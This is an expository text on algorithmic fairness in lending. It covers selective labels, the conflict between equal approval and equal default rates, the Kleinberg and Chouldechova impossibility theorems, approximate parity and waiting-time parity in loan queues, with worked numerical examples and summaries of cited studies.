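Waiting longer does not supply the other missing data, the outcomes of rejected applicants. A bank improves its predictions using the results of the loans it made, so its mistakes about people it rejects can persist. If Group 2 applicants with scores of 0.5 would actually repay 70% of the time, the bank will keep rejecting them and never find out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

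Default-rate parity concerns only people who got loans, so the missing outcomes of rejected applicants don't affect it. They matter when someone uses borrowers to draw conclusions about the whole group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, proved that a gap of zero between groups among accepted applicants does not guarantee a gap of zero among all applicants. They considered three criteria: equal base rates, equally accurate decisions and equal opportunity. For equal opportunity, the check on accepted applicants is uninformative because all of them were approved, so the gap is always zero.

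An obvious fix is to have a model guess the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out the error this introduces. For the gap in base rates,

measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₂e₂)

where r is the share of a group that the bank rejects and e is the average amount by which the model overstates repayment among those rejected. Suppose the bank rejects 20% of Group 1 and 60% of Group 2, and the model understates repayment by 10 percentage points in both groups. The error is then 0.2 × (−0.1) − 0.6 × (−0.1) = 0.04. Although the model is equally wrong about both groups, it exaggerates Group 1's advantage by 4 points, because the bank relies on guesses for three times as many people in Group 2.

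Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the model's errors from accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. This works only if an earlier policy gave everyone the bank might reject some chance of acceptance. A fixed cut-off gives no chance to applicants who fall below it. Their learning algorithm, SELLF, therefore accepts some riskier applicants to keep the accepted and rejected groups from becoming too different.

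SELLF was tested in a simulated loan market where the lender gains 0.2 units on each repaid loan and loses 0.8 on each default. Three existing algorithms designed to limit unfairness, but which measured it only among accepted applicants, had equal-opportunity gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points. An algorithm that did not account for fairness had a gap of 38 points. SELLF reduced the gap to 3 points, slightly below the 5 points of a comparison algorithm that had access to every applicant's true outcome.

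The improvement reduced profit by about 60%. Each lender started with 1,000 units. The one that ignored fairness finished with about 1,625, and SELLF finished with 1,246. In a simulation of school admissions, where the criterion was equal base rates, no algorithm reached the target gap of 5 points.

In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) start from the profit a bank misses when it rejects someone who would have repaid. They also stress that a bank's predictions are less certain for groups it has rarely lent to. Suppose the cut-off is 0.75 and two applicants score 0.70, one with a margin of error of 0.10 and the other with a margin of 0.02. The first applicant may well belong above the cut-off, and the bank would learn more from a trial loan to her than from one to the second.

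One study compared five ways of lending on artificial data over a series of quarterly rounds. The first was an ordinary model with no trial loans. The next three made trial loans to some uncertain applicants: one chose them at random, one by their predicted chance of repaying, and one from those whose margin of error reached the cut-off. The fifth made no trial loans but added estimated outcomes for rejected applicants to the profit the model was trained to maximise.

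In the main experiments, the fifth method reduced gaps between groups with little or no loss of profit when the repayment records were biased against one group. But in a much larger set of runs in the appendix, it was consistently the least profitable method, and it had some of the largest gaps when the bias was in applicants' recorded resources instead. Trial loans to the applicants most likely to repay earned the most in nearly every condition. Lee and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every situation.

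The definition of the fifth method is also inconsistent. The general formula for the bank's utility counts rejecting an applicant who would have repaid as a loss, but the formula used for training counts it as a gain, so it is hard to say why the method narrowed the gaps when it did. The case for trial loans does not depend on this, but some of those loans will default, and the borrowers will bear part of the harm.

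### Who bears the cost of a default gap

A lender loses money on each default, but lending to a group with a higher default rate can still be profitable. The platform in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers, and FHA insurance protects mortgage lenders against much of the loss. Ross traced who bears the cost of defaults under different policies. If lenders must apply the same standard to everyone, they pass the cost on to other borrowers and to depositors through interest rates. If they may treat race as a sign of risk, the cost falls mainly on Black households, who get fewer loans and face quicker foreclosure. A subsidy would move the cost to taxpayers. Ross preferred the first option, on the principle that lenders should not punish individuals for their group's record.

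Borrowers who default can lose their homes and their credit standing. Elzayn and colleagues therefore treat the default gap as a harm to Black Americans, whether or not lenders caused it. Under the outcome test, by contrast, the same gap is a sign that lenders were generous to the group that defaults more.

To close the gap between the two groups of 100 applicants, the bank could raise Group 2's cut-off from 0.55 to 0.65. It would then turn away 20 people, of whom 8 would have defaulted and 12 would have repaid. Group 2 gains only if a default hurts a borrower more than one and a half times as much as a repaid loan helps. The same calculation for the bank's profits can give a different answer. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, as in the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, it would not want to lend to anyone in either group who scores below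 0.8.

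## Why equal approval rates and equal default rates conflict

Raising Group 2's cut-off from 0.55 to 0.65 brought the two default rates together but widened the approval gap from 10 percentage points to 30. Ferguson and Peters (1995), in *What Constitutes Evidence of Discrimination in Lending?*, showed that a bank faces this conflict whenever one group of applicants is less creditworthy than the other. They argued that if a bank that denies minority applicants more often had used the same cut-off for both groups, minority borrowers would also have defaulted more often. Equal default rates therefore imply discrimination against the minority, rather than clearing the bank as a popular argument claimed, and equal denial rates imply discrimination against the majority. "Discrimination" here means only that the bank used different cut-offs for the two groups, whatever its reasons.

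### A bank with three risk bands

Suppose a bank knows each applicant's chance of default, and 100 people apply from each of two groups.

| Default risk | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 30 |
| 15% | 30 | 40 |
| 30% | 10 | 30 |

If the bank approves the first two bands in both groups, it lends to 90 people from A and 70 from B. It can expect 7.5 defaults in each group, so A's default rate is 8.3% and B's is 10.7%. Under this uniform threshold, group B has a lower approval rate and a higher default rate.

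| Policy | A approved | B approved | A's default rate | B's default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off | 90 | 70 | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| Equal approvals | 90 | 90 | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Equal default rates | 90 | 45 | 8.3% | 8.3% |

To match A's 90 approvals, the bank has to lend to 20 more people from B, each with a 30% risk of default, which nearly triples the gap in default rates. To match A's default rate, it can approve only 15 of the 40 people in B's middle band, which widens the gap in approval rates from 20 points to 45.

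The bank could also leave B alone and change how many applicants it approves from A. Cutting A's approvals to 70 would lower A's default rate to 6.4%, further from the 10.7% among B's approved applicants. Approving everyone in A would raise A's default rate to 10.5%, still slightly below B's.

### Deriving the result

The general result follows from four assumptions:

- The bank knows each applicant's chance of default, and group membership adds no further information.
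- Loan terms are fixed, so the bank decides only whether to lend.
- The bank approves everyone whose risk is below a cut-off.
- Risk varies continuously, and Group B's share of the applicants rises steadily with risk.

Suppose also that every loan has ended and that the groups are large enough for luck to average out. Start with the same cut-off, c, for both groups. More of B's applicants are above it, so the bank denies B more often. For the people it approves,

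default rate = c − average margin

where the margin is the distance between a person's risk and the cut-off. Because B's share of applicants rises with risk, B's approved applicants are bunched closer to the cut-off. Their average margin is smaller and their default rate is higher.

Now suppose the bank can change B's cut-off. To bring B's approval rate up to A's, it must raise the cut-off above c and accept more risk from B than from A. But it must lower the cut-off below c to bring B's default rate down to A's, so no cut-off for B can equalise both rates.

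The assumption about B's rising share also underlies Gaebler and Goel's combined test. Lower average creditworthiness in B does not by itself make the default rates differ. Suppose everyone in A has a risk below 20%, half of B has the same distribution of risk as A, and the other half of B has a risk of 30%. With a cut-off of 20%, the bank approves everyone in A and denies half of B, yet the default rates among borrowers are equal. The default rates are also equal if the three-band bank lends only to people with a 5% risk. It then approves 60 people from A and 30 from B, and 5% of the borrowers in each group default.

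Real lenders do not know anyone's exact risk. *Self-selection and Discrimination in Credit Markets* (Longhofer and Peters, 1998) models a lender that sees only a noisy signal of each applicant's chance of repaying. The lender combines this signal with its beliefs about the pool of applicants and approves those whose expected chance is high enough. The derivation above still works if "risk" means the lender's best estimate and those estimates are right on average in each group. But it becomes less clear what a uniform standard is, because if B's pool is riskier, an applicant from B needs a better signal to reach the same expected chance of repayment. A lender with one cut-off for expected risk is then practising statistical discrimination. In this model, the two groups are equally creditworthy in the population, and their applicant pools differ only because minority applicants take bigotry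 into account when they decide where to apply. As a result, minority borrowers default less often than White borrowers at bigoted banks and more often at banks that discriminate statistically.

Fixed loan terms are also a simplification. *On the Economics of Discrimination in Credit Markets* (Han 2001) counts the Ferguson and Peters model among those in which discrimination affects only the underwriting standard. Berkovec and colleagues made the same simplification in their study of FHA loans. In Han's model, lenders also choose the interest rate and the size of the loan. A prejudiced lender charges minority borrowers more, and the higher payments make them default more often than equally creditworthy majority borrowers. Equal default rates therefore no longer show that the lender held the minority to a stricter standard. The derivation also treats risk as settled at approval, although debt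 relief can change it later and applicants may respond to the rule.

The US mortgage market has the pattern that a uniform cut-off would produce, with more denials and more defaults among Black than White applicants. Data from Elzayn and colleagues suggest that selection does little to make the approved groups alike. Among applications since 2018, the median credit score was 678 for Black applicants and 739 for White applicants. Among loans matched to payment records, the medians were 694 and 751, so the gap narrowed only from 61 points to 57. The comparison is rough because the two sets of records do not cover exactly the same loans.

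### Average risk at every approval rate

A uniform cut-off is only one way to choose. To check every pair of cut-offs at once, rank each group from safest to riskiest and calculate the average risk of its safest 10%, 20% and so on. If q(u) is the risk of the person at rank u, with ranks running from 0 to 1, the average risk of the safest fraction a is

R(a) = (1/a) ∫₀ᵃ q(u) du

Plotting R(a) against a gives one curve for each group. For the bank with three risk bands, the curves pass through these points:

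| Safest share of the group | A's average risk | B's average risk | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| 40% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 4.0 |
| 60% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 |
| 70% | 6.4% | 10.7% | 4.3 |
| 80% | 7.5% | 13.1% | 5.6 |
| 90% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 6.7 |
| 100% | 10.5% | 16.5% | 6.0 |

Under a threshold rule, the bank approves the safest applicants in each group, drawing lots within a band if the cut-off falls inside it. Its result for each group is therefore a point on that group's curve. Admission parity requires the two points to have the same horizontal position, and default-rate parity requires them to have the same height. The bank can satisfy both criteria only if the two points coincide where the curves meet.

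Here the curves coincide up to 30% and differ at every rate above that. A bank with money for only 30 loans per group could satisfy both criteria, but it would turn away 30 people from group A who are as safe as anyone it approved.

Curves can also cross if the riskier group has more very safe people as well as more very risky ones. Suppose Group C has 70 applicants with a 5% risk and 30 with a 30% risk, so its average risk is 12.5%, compared with 10.5% for A. If the bank approves the safest 77 people from each group, both default rates are about 7.2%. But the bank then approves seven people from C with a 30% risk while rejecting 13 people from A with a 15% risk. The slope of a curve depends on how much riskier the marginal applicant is than the average approved one. Where curves cross at different slopes, the marginal applicants therefore have different risks, and the groups must have different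 cut-offs.

Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, found a similar conflict in a simulated college. They plotted possible admission policies by the number of students who graduate and the number of minority students admitted, and marked how far each departed from parity. Equal treatment of the two groups was generally incompatible with equal graduation rates among those admitted. Of the efficient policies, meaning those that cannot improve on one count without losing on the other, one gave equal treatment but none gave equal graduation rates. Ferguson and Peters' result suggests why. To equalise graduation rates, the college has to hold the weaker group to a stricter standard, so it admits fewer minority students and passes over some who were more likely to graduate than the students it takes instead.

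### Parity by rejecting safe applicants

A bank that does not insist on lending to the safest people first has more freedom. Suppose it approves 70 people from each group. From B it takes the first two bands, as before. From A it takes 45 people with a 5% risk, 15 with a 15% risk and all 10 with a 30% risk. Expected defaults in A are

45 × 0.05 + 15 × 0.15 + 10 × 0.30 = 7.5

B also has 7.5 expected defaults, so both groups have an approval rate of 70% and a default rate of 10.7%. The bank satisfies both criteria exactly, although the groups differ in risk.

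The bank does this by rejecting 15 of A's safest applicants while accepting all of its riskiest. Other mixes also work, but they all reject at least 15 people with a 5% risk and accept at least four with a 30% risk. Choosing 70 people from A by lottery would give a default rate of 10.5%, so the bank has to choose slightly worse than at random. It approves 71% of the people in A who would default and 70% of those who would repay. Accepting A's 70 safest applicants would have resulted in three fewer defaults.

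The bank can therefore satisfy both criteria if it gives up sensible selection, but only up to 76 approvals per group. At that limit, the riskiest 76 people in A have the same default rate as the safest 76 in B, about 12.2%.

A bank might make such choices even if it cared only about default-rate parity. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (2022) proves that the most accurate rule with equal success rates among those selected may reject the most qualified members of the stronger group. The proof applies when the stronger group as a whole succeeds more often than the selected members of the weaker group, and the weaker group is a large enough share of the population.

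The three-band bank meets the condition on success rates, since A's applicants as a whole default 10.5% of the time and B's approved applicants default 10.7% of the time. If it sticks to cut-offs, it can equalize default rates by approving everyone in A and lowering B's approvals from 70 to about 67. It can also keep all 70 from B and reject about four of the safest people in A, which raises A's default rate to B's. If B had ten times as many applicants as A, the bank would have to reject either about 33 acceptable borrowers from B or about four from A.

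Wilms and Heitz (2026) studied the best trade-offs between an institution's goals and a wide range of fairness measures in *Fairness vs Performance*. When fairness is measured by the gap in approval rates, the best rule always approves the most promising people in each group, though the cut-offs may differ between groups. For some other measures, the best rule can prefer people with a lower chance of success, which critics call cherry-picking. An auditor who saw only approval and default rates could not tell a cherry-picking bank from a sensible one whose groups were equally risky.

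### The impossibility theorems

Researchers often cite two theorems as proof that fairness criteria conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces similar results to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests showed that several definitions of a fair test could not all hold at once. The modern theorems came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants had received high-risk labels nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups.

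Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions on a score. In lending terms, they are:

- calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.8, 80% repay
- balance for the positive class: people who will repay have the same average score in each group
- balance for the negative class: people who will default have the same average score in each group

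They proved that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the lender can predict perfectly who will repay. A short calculation shows why. Let s₁ be the average score of future repayers and s₀ the average score of future defaulters. Balance makes both averages the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, p, so

p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

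which rearranges to

s₀ / (1 − s₁) = p / (1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side differs if their base rates differ. The only exception is when future repayers score exactly 1 and future defaulters score exactly 0. In the three-band example, which has calibrated scores, future repayers average 0.90 in A and 0.85 in B, and future defaulters average 0.84 in A and 0.78 in B.

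Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked with decisions instead of scores. She proved that if base rates differ and a flag is equally accurate for both groups, the groups must differ in at least one error rate. In lending terms, let d be the default rate among approved applicants. Then

share of defaulters approved = p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d) × share of repayers approved

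This equation comes from counting the same loans in two ways. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is d/(1 − d), which is also the number of defaulters the bank approved divided by the number of repayers it approved. If d is the same in both groups but p differs, the two approval shares cannot both match across the groups.

The mismatch can be large. When the three-band bank equalised default rates at 8.3% by approving 90 people from A and 45 from B, it approved 92% of A's future repayers and 49% of B's, along with 71% of A's future defaulters and 23% of B's. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so any cut-off at which COMPAS satisfied predictive parity had to produce unequal error rates.

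Neither theorem covers admission parity together with default-rate parity. Kleinberg and colleagues state conditions on scores, which a bank could satisfy or violate before it approved anyone. They distinguish their balance conditions from equal average scores across whole groups, which is closer to admission parity. They consider equal average scores often neither feasible nor desirable in the settings they discuss. Chouldechova's theorem includes predictive parity, the counterpart of default-rate parity, but relates it to error rates, not admission rates. She mentions equal selection rates but does not pursue them because they are hard to justify for predicting crime. The bank that took 45, 15 and 10 people from A's bands contradicts neither theorem, because its error rates differ between the groups.

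Matsui Smola and Smola proved that when base rates differ between groups, no score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency. Independence means that the score has the same distribution in each group. Sufficiency means that people with the same score have the same chance of a good outcome in each group. If the score is just a yes or a no, independence is admission parity. Sufficiency is stricter than default-rate parity, because it requires that the groups have equal default rates among the people the bank approves and also that the people it rejects would have defaulted equally often in each group.

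The contradiction arises from requiring rejected applicants to have the same default risk in each group. A group's overall default risk is a weighted average of the risks among its approved and rejected members. If both risks and the approval rate match across groups, the overall risks must match too. In the 70-per-group example, the approved applicants default 10.7% of the time in each group, but the rejected applicants would have defaulted 10% of the time in A and 30% in B. Default-rate parity covers only approved applicants, so the bank in this example can satisfy both it and admission parity.

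### When approximate parity is good enough

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility theorems matter less in practice because people who build these systems usually accept small differences between groups. They allowed each measure to differ by a set tolerance and looked for combinations of error rates that were still possible. They derived a formula for equal accuracy and equal error rates, and used computation for predictive parity and equal error rates, the combination in Chouldechova's theorem. They found many acceptable solutions even when base rates differed moderately, and experiments on five real datasets supported this. Solutions were often easier to find when an institution had few places to fill.

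Their formula shows how much a tolerance loosens the constraint. Suppose accuracy, the share of future repayers rejected and the share of future defaulters approved must each match across groups. With no tolerance and unequal base rates, the two error shares must equal each other. With a tolerance of t on each measure and a base-rate gap of g, they can differ by up to 2t/g. If the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the gap is 10, they can differ by up to 40 points. Even this small tolerance removes much of the constraint because it is large relative to the gap.

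Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This is compatible with the findings of Bell and colleagues, who measured how close to equal or perfect these must be at tolerances that practitioners might accept. Matsui Smola and Smola also conclude that approximate fairness is possible, with a trade-off that worsens as the gap in base rates grows.

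Bell and colleagues cite several other studies in support. Rodolfa and colleagues reduced gaps in error rates in four public-policy problems with negligible loss of precision. Hsu and colleagues designed a method that aims for demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. Their study is the most relevant of these because demographic parity corresponds to equal admission rates and predictive parity to equal default rates. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a position paper, draws on the same line of research to argue that impossibility results often overstate practical trade-offs.

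The three-band bank can also come fairly close to meeting both criteria. If it approves 70 people from each group, safest first, approvals match exactly and default rates differ by 4.3 points, which is within a 5-point tolerance. With 40 approvals per group, the gap is 2.5 points. Parity is generally easier here when the bank makes fewer loans, as in the experiments by Bell and colleagues, although the gap does not grow steadily as approvals increase.

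The tolerance is hard to choose. A 4.3-point difference would be minor between approval rates of 70% and 74.3%, but between default rates of 6.4% and 10.7% it means that one group defaults two-thirds more often. Bell and colleagues suggest that gaps of 2, 5 or even 10 points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the context. If a regulator applied the 10-point figure to denial and default rates, the US mortgage market would pass on both, even though Black borrowers defaulted 3.6 times as often as White borrowers in the loans that Elzayn and colleagues studied. The Black–White gap in those default rates was about 6 points, and the gap in the denial rates that Bhutta and colleagues studied was about 9 points.

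## Waiting-time parity and its effect on the other two criteria

Approved borrowers join a queue, and staff can work on only so many files at once. As long as staff never sit idle while files are waiting, changing the order of service can shorten one group's average wait only by lengthening the other's. The exact relation is Kleinrock's conservation law. Gupta, Hemachandra and Venkateswaran (2018), in *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues*, give a general version, which for two groups and a single server is

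ρ₁w₁ + ρ₂w₂ = ρW₀ / (1 − ρ)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the groups' average waits before work on their files begins. A group's load, ρ₁ or ρ₂, is the share of the server's time that its files take up, and ρ is the total load. The base delay, W₀, is the average time a new arrival waits for the server to finish the file in progress. The right side does not depend on the order of service.

Suppose Group 1's load is 0.5, Group 2's is 0.3 and the base delay is one day. The server is busy 80% of the time, and the right side is 0.8 × 1 / 0.2 = 4. The waits can then vary a great deal, but the weighted sum stays the same:

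| Order of service | Group 1's wait (days) | Group 2's wait (days) | 0.5 × w₁ + 0.3 × w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Group 1 always first | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Weighted lottery | 4.1 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Group 2 always first | 7.1 | 1.4 | 4 |

In the weighted lottery, staff draw the next file at random, and each Group 1 file is twice as likely to be drawn as each Group 2 file. Each day cut from Group 1's average wait adds about 1.7 days (0.5/0.3) to Group 2's, because Group 2's files make up less of the work.

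The only equal waits on this line are five days each. Any other split leaves one group waiting longer, so Gupta and colleagues call first come, first served "min-max fair" and describe it as the only rule with this property. But by a formula they report, an even lottery, in which every waiting file has the same chance, also gives both groups an average wait of five days, though with more very short and very long waits.

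The law assumes that applications arrive at random, that staff finish each file before starting another, and that they can't tell in advance how long a particular file will take. If they could pick out the quick files and do them first, the weighted sum could fall. More capacity would also shorten waits. Under first come, first served, if staff handled every file in 20% less time, both groups would wait 1.8 days instead of 5.

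MAFE-Loan works in a similar way. It caps payouts, so the same number of people stay in the queue whatever the order, and when the Disbursement Agent moves one borrower up, another moves down.

### Problems with comparing average waits

A group's average wait can look shorter than it should when some people give up waiting. Suppose 100 approved borrowers in each group face the same queue, in which half the payouts take two days and half take ten. Everyone in Group 1 waits for the money, so the group's average is six days. In Group 2, the 50 people facing the longer wait drop out after four days because sellers won't hold the houses they want to buy. Group 2's average is two days if the bank counts only funded borrowers, and three if it includes the time the others spent waiting. Group 2 looks better served on both measures, but half of its borrowers never got a loan. Deaths on a transplant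 waiting list can distort the average in the same way.

A bank that publishes average waits should also publish the share of approved borrowers who received the money. The conservation law also fails when borrowers drop out, because the people who leave use no staff time and shorten the queue for those who stay.

Waiting can also change a person's case. Khokhar, O'Reilly and Turner (2026), in *Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities*, model a queue in which lower-priority people may leave, or may get worse and move into the higher-priority class. They warn that under strict priority, some people may not be served until they have deteriorated and may need more service. Their model therefore gives lower-priority people some chance of being served next, even when higher-priority people are waiting.

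Equal waits can also harm one group more than the other. Suppose each day of delay costs a Group 1 borrower $10 and a Group 2 borrower $30, perhaps because more of Group 2 are buying homes and more of Group 1 are refinancing. Assume files from both groups take equally long to process. With the loads above, first come, first served costs the average borrower $87.50. Serving Group 2 first cuts this to about $61, although Group 1 then waits five times as long as Group 2.

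Gupta and colleagues use the conservation law to derive the general rule for minimizing such costs. The group with the larger ratio c/ρ should go first, where c is the cost of adding a day to that group's average wait. Unless the two ratios are equal, the lowest-cost policy gives one group strict priority. When urgency differs between groups, it may make more sense to compare waits among equally urgent cases than among everyone.

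### The longest waits and the call-centre experiment

An institution can compare the groups' longest waits instead of their averages. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* does this in a simulated call centre, where callers from two groups wait for one of several agents and hang up if they run out of patience. The manager chooses among 12 policies. Under each policy, agents take callers in order of arrival while the queue is shorter than a set length (5, 10 or 15) and switch to a chosen order when it is longer. That order can be priority for either group, a weighted priority or order of arrival again. The three policies that keep order of arrival should work identically, because the switch changes nothing.

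A policy counts as fair if the average of the longest 10% of waits differs between the groups by no more than 184.42 time units. The best fair policy is the one with the lowest combined penalty for waiting, hang-ups and complexity. Callers who hang up count as having waited until they left. The penalty for hang-ups looks too small, because a policy could improve its score by driving callers away early. Even if every caller hung up, the penalty would equal that for only eight time units of average waiting, while the allowed gap between the groups' longest waits is 184.

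The experiment compared four ways of dividing a limited number of simulated days among the policies, so it does not show which order of service is fairest. The method that concentrated on the hardest comparisons found the best fair policy most often, or nearly so, at every simulation budget. An existing method for problems with constraints came close. A method that considered only overall performance did poorly. Even with 20,000 samples, its main errors were rejecting the best fair policy as unfair and ranking the fair policies wrongly.

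In a simpler experiment in the same paper, the two groups' waits had distributions of the same shape, but one group's waits were longer by a constant. The gap was therefore the same for averages, 90th percentiles and the longest tenth of waits, so requiring parity in any of these allowed the same policies. But when very long waits were fairly common, checking parity in the longest tenth took more than three times as many samples as checking parity in the averages.

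Gaps close to the limit are especially hard to judge. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the tolerance and the point where the best policy changes, so halving that distance quadruples the number. A simulator can generate more samples by running more days, but a bank is limited to its actual borrowers. In the first example of a loan pipeline, the bank had funded 240 people from Group 2, so a comparison of the longest tenth of waits would use 24 of them.

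### One queue or two

Whether equal waits conflict with the other two criteria depends on how the bank organises the queue. If all approved borrowers join a single queue and staff take them in order of arrival, the groups have the same average wait whatever their admission rates. If the bank then raises its cut-off for Group 2, reducing that group's load from 0.3 to 0.2, the average wait falls from 5 days to 2.9 for both groups, assuming that all files take equally long on average. The bank can therefore set its cut-offs to achieve admission parity or default-rate parity without creating a gap in waits. A gap can still appear if the groups apply at different times, for example if one applies mainly during a spring rush.

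With separate queues, each group's wait depends on its own admission rate. A bank might have separate queues because the groups use different branches or loan programmes. Suppose each group sends in 10 applications a week and has its own team, which can process 10 approved files a week. In the standard model with random arrivals and processing times, the average time from approval to payout, in weeks, is

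1 / (10 − files approved per week)

The table applies this formula to the bank with three risk bands, where equal approval rates conflicted with equal default rates. The last column shows the result if the two teams share one queue and whichever team is free takes the next file.

| Policy | Approved (A, B) | Default rate (A, B) | Weeks, separate queues (A, B) | Weeks, shared queue (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
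| Same cut-off | 90%, 70% | 8.3%, 10.7% | 1.00, 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Equal default rates | 90%, 45% | 8.3%, 8.3% | 1.00, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Equal approvals | 90%, 90% | 8.3%, 15.0% | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.53 |

With separate queues, admission parity also equalises waits, while default-rate parity widens the gap in waits compared with a uniform threshold. The gap favours Group B, whose applicants get fewer loans but wait less for them. Someone who looked only at waiting times would conclude that the bank was treating Group B better.

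The conflict arises because the bank has given both teams the same capacity. If it approves 90% of Group A and 45% of Group B, it can move staff so that A's team processes 12.25 files a week and B's team 7.75. Both groups then wait 0.31 weeks. Sharing one queue works even better, because neither team is idle while the other has a backlog. Group A's wait falls from one week under the original split to 0.18 weeks, and Group B's hardly changes. This requires staff who can handle either group's files.

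### Ranking borrowers by risk

A bank can also rank its queue, as in MAFE-Loan, instead of taking borrowers in order of arrival. Suppose the three-band bank has one queue and one team, and always pays the safest borrowers first. Under a uniform threshold, the team is busy 80% of the time and the base delay is one day. Files take equally long whatever their risk, and each band has its own place in the order. The average waits are:

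| Policy | Group A's wait (days) | Group B's wait (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Equal default rates | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Equal approvals | 4.8 | 17.7 |

With a uniform threshold, B's borrowers wait longer because more of them are in the middle band, even though the ranking ignores group membership. Under equal approvals, the 20 extra borrowers from B's riskiest band are always last in line. They wait 56 days on average, which raises B's average.

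Equal default rates lead to equal waits in this example because, with only two risk bands, groups with the same default rate must also have the same mix of risks. In each group, two-thirds of the approved borrowers have a 5% risk and one-third have a 15% risk. With more bands, different mixes can produce the same default rate, so the waits may differ. Still, when the bank ranks borrowers by risk, waiting-time parity tends to occur with default-rate parity and conflict with admission parity, which is the reverse of the pattern for separate queues.

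Ranking by urgency can also produce a gap in average waits between groups, even if staff treat every urgent case alike. That gap need not match any gap in admission or default rates, because urgent cases may have a low or high risk of default.

### Time spent checking files

MAFE-Loan's bank scores applicants instantly, whereas a real lender takes time to value the house and verify documents. US mortgage data usually measure the time from application to a final decision or closing. That interval includes much of the lender's checking, so it is longer than the wait from approval to payout, which waiting-time parity compares.

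Careful checking appears to reduce defaults. *Screen More, Sell Later* (Adelino, Wei and Zhao, 2025) studied mortgages from 2002 to 2006 that lenders sold to investors without government backing. Lenders could sell low-documentation loans more easily when the borrower's credit score was above 620. Loans just below that score took longer to process and defaulted less than loans just above it. Borrowers just above and below 620 should be nearly alike, so the difference in defaults probably came from how carefully lenders checked them. The jump in processing time at 620 was much weaker among fully documented loans.

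In the wider sample, loans that took longer to process also defaulted less, once Adelino and colleagues had accounted for recorded risk. Lenders spent more time on borrowers who looked riskier, so a simple comparison of processing times and defaults could be misleading.

A bank could lower the default rate of a riskier group with extra checks, but these would take staff time. In the queue with loads of 0.5 and 0.3, suppose the two groups' files previously took equally long and staff now spend 20% longer on each Group 2 file. Under first come, first served, the average wait before work begins rises from 5 days to 8.3 for both groups. Group 2's files also take longer to process, so their average total time is longer even though both groups have the same average wait. The extra checks may also lead to more rejections, which would affect admission parity.

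Where house prices have risen, a group's waits may fall because the lender is checking the group's applications less. Choi and Kim, in *Are Collateral and Lender Screening Efforts Substitutes?*, used confidential HMDA records from 2013 to 2019 to compare the same bank's lending in different counties at the same time. The bank processed mortgages faster and approved more of them where house prices had risen more. A more valuable house protects the lender if the borrower defaults, so the lender has less reason to check carefully. The effect was stronger when a surge of applications had stretched the bank's staff.

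### Processing times for Black mortgage borrowers

Wei and Zhao (2022), in *Racial Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, used HMDA data from 2001 to 2006 and found racial disparities in both waiting time and loan type in the US mortgage market before the 2008 financial crisis. Black borrowers waited longer than White borrowers for loans that lenders sold to government-sponsored enterprises such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages and package them for investors, but they were underrepresented among those loans. They were overrepresented among "private-label" loans, which private firms packaged without government backing and which took about as long to process for Black borrowers as for White borrowers.

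Rajan, in *Paper Spotlight*, a summary of the study, gives the main estimates of how much longer Black borrowers waited than White borrowers:

| Comparison | Extra days for Black borrowers |
|---|---|
| Overall estimate | 1.8 |
| Within the same lender | 3.4 |
| Loans sold to government-sponsored enterprises, 2001–03 | up to 7.2 |
| Private-label loans | almost 1 day less |

The gap nearly doubles when comparing borrowers at the same lender, because Black borrowers tended to use faster lenders. Wei and Zhao also found that Black borrowers were concentrated in faster segments of the market and in loan types that lenders processed faster. The faster segments, lenders and loan types all had higher default rates later. Rajan suggests that many Black borrowers took non-standard loans because they had difficulty getting loans that the government-sponsored enterprises would buy.

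Black borrowers can wait less on average than White borrowers even if they never wait less for the same kind of loan. Suppose, hypothetically, that government-sponsored loans take 50 days for White borrowers and 57 for Black borrowers, while private-label loans take 30 days for everyone. If 70% of White borrowers and 30% of Black borrowers have government-sponsored loans, the overall averages are 44 days for White borrowers and about 38 for Black borrowers. Wei and Zhao's data had the same reversal. Vickery (2021), in *Discussion of Racial Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, notes that Black borrowers had shorter processing times before Wei and Zhao added controls.

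An overall comparison of waits would therefore have hidden the longer waits for government-sponsored loans. It would also have made the shift into private-label lending look like good service. Private-label borrowers got their money quickly, but many had a type of loan that was more likely to end in default.

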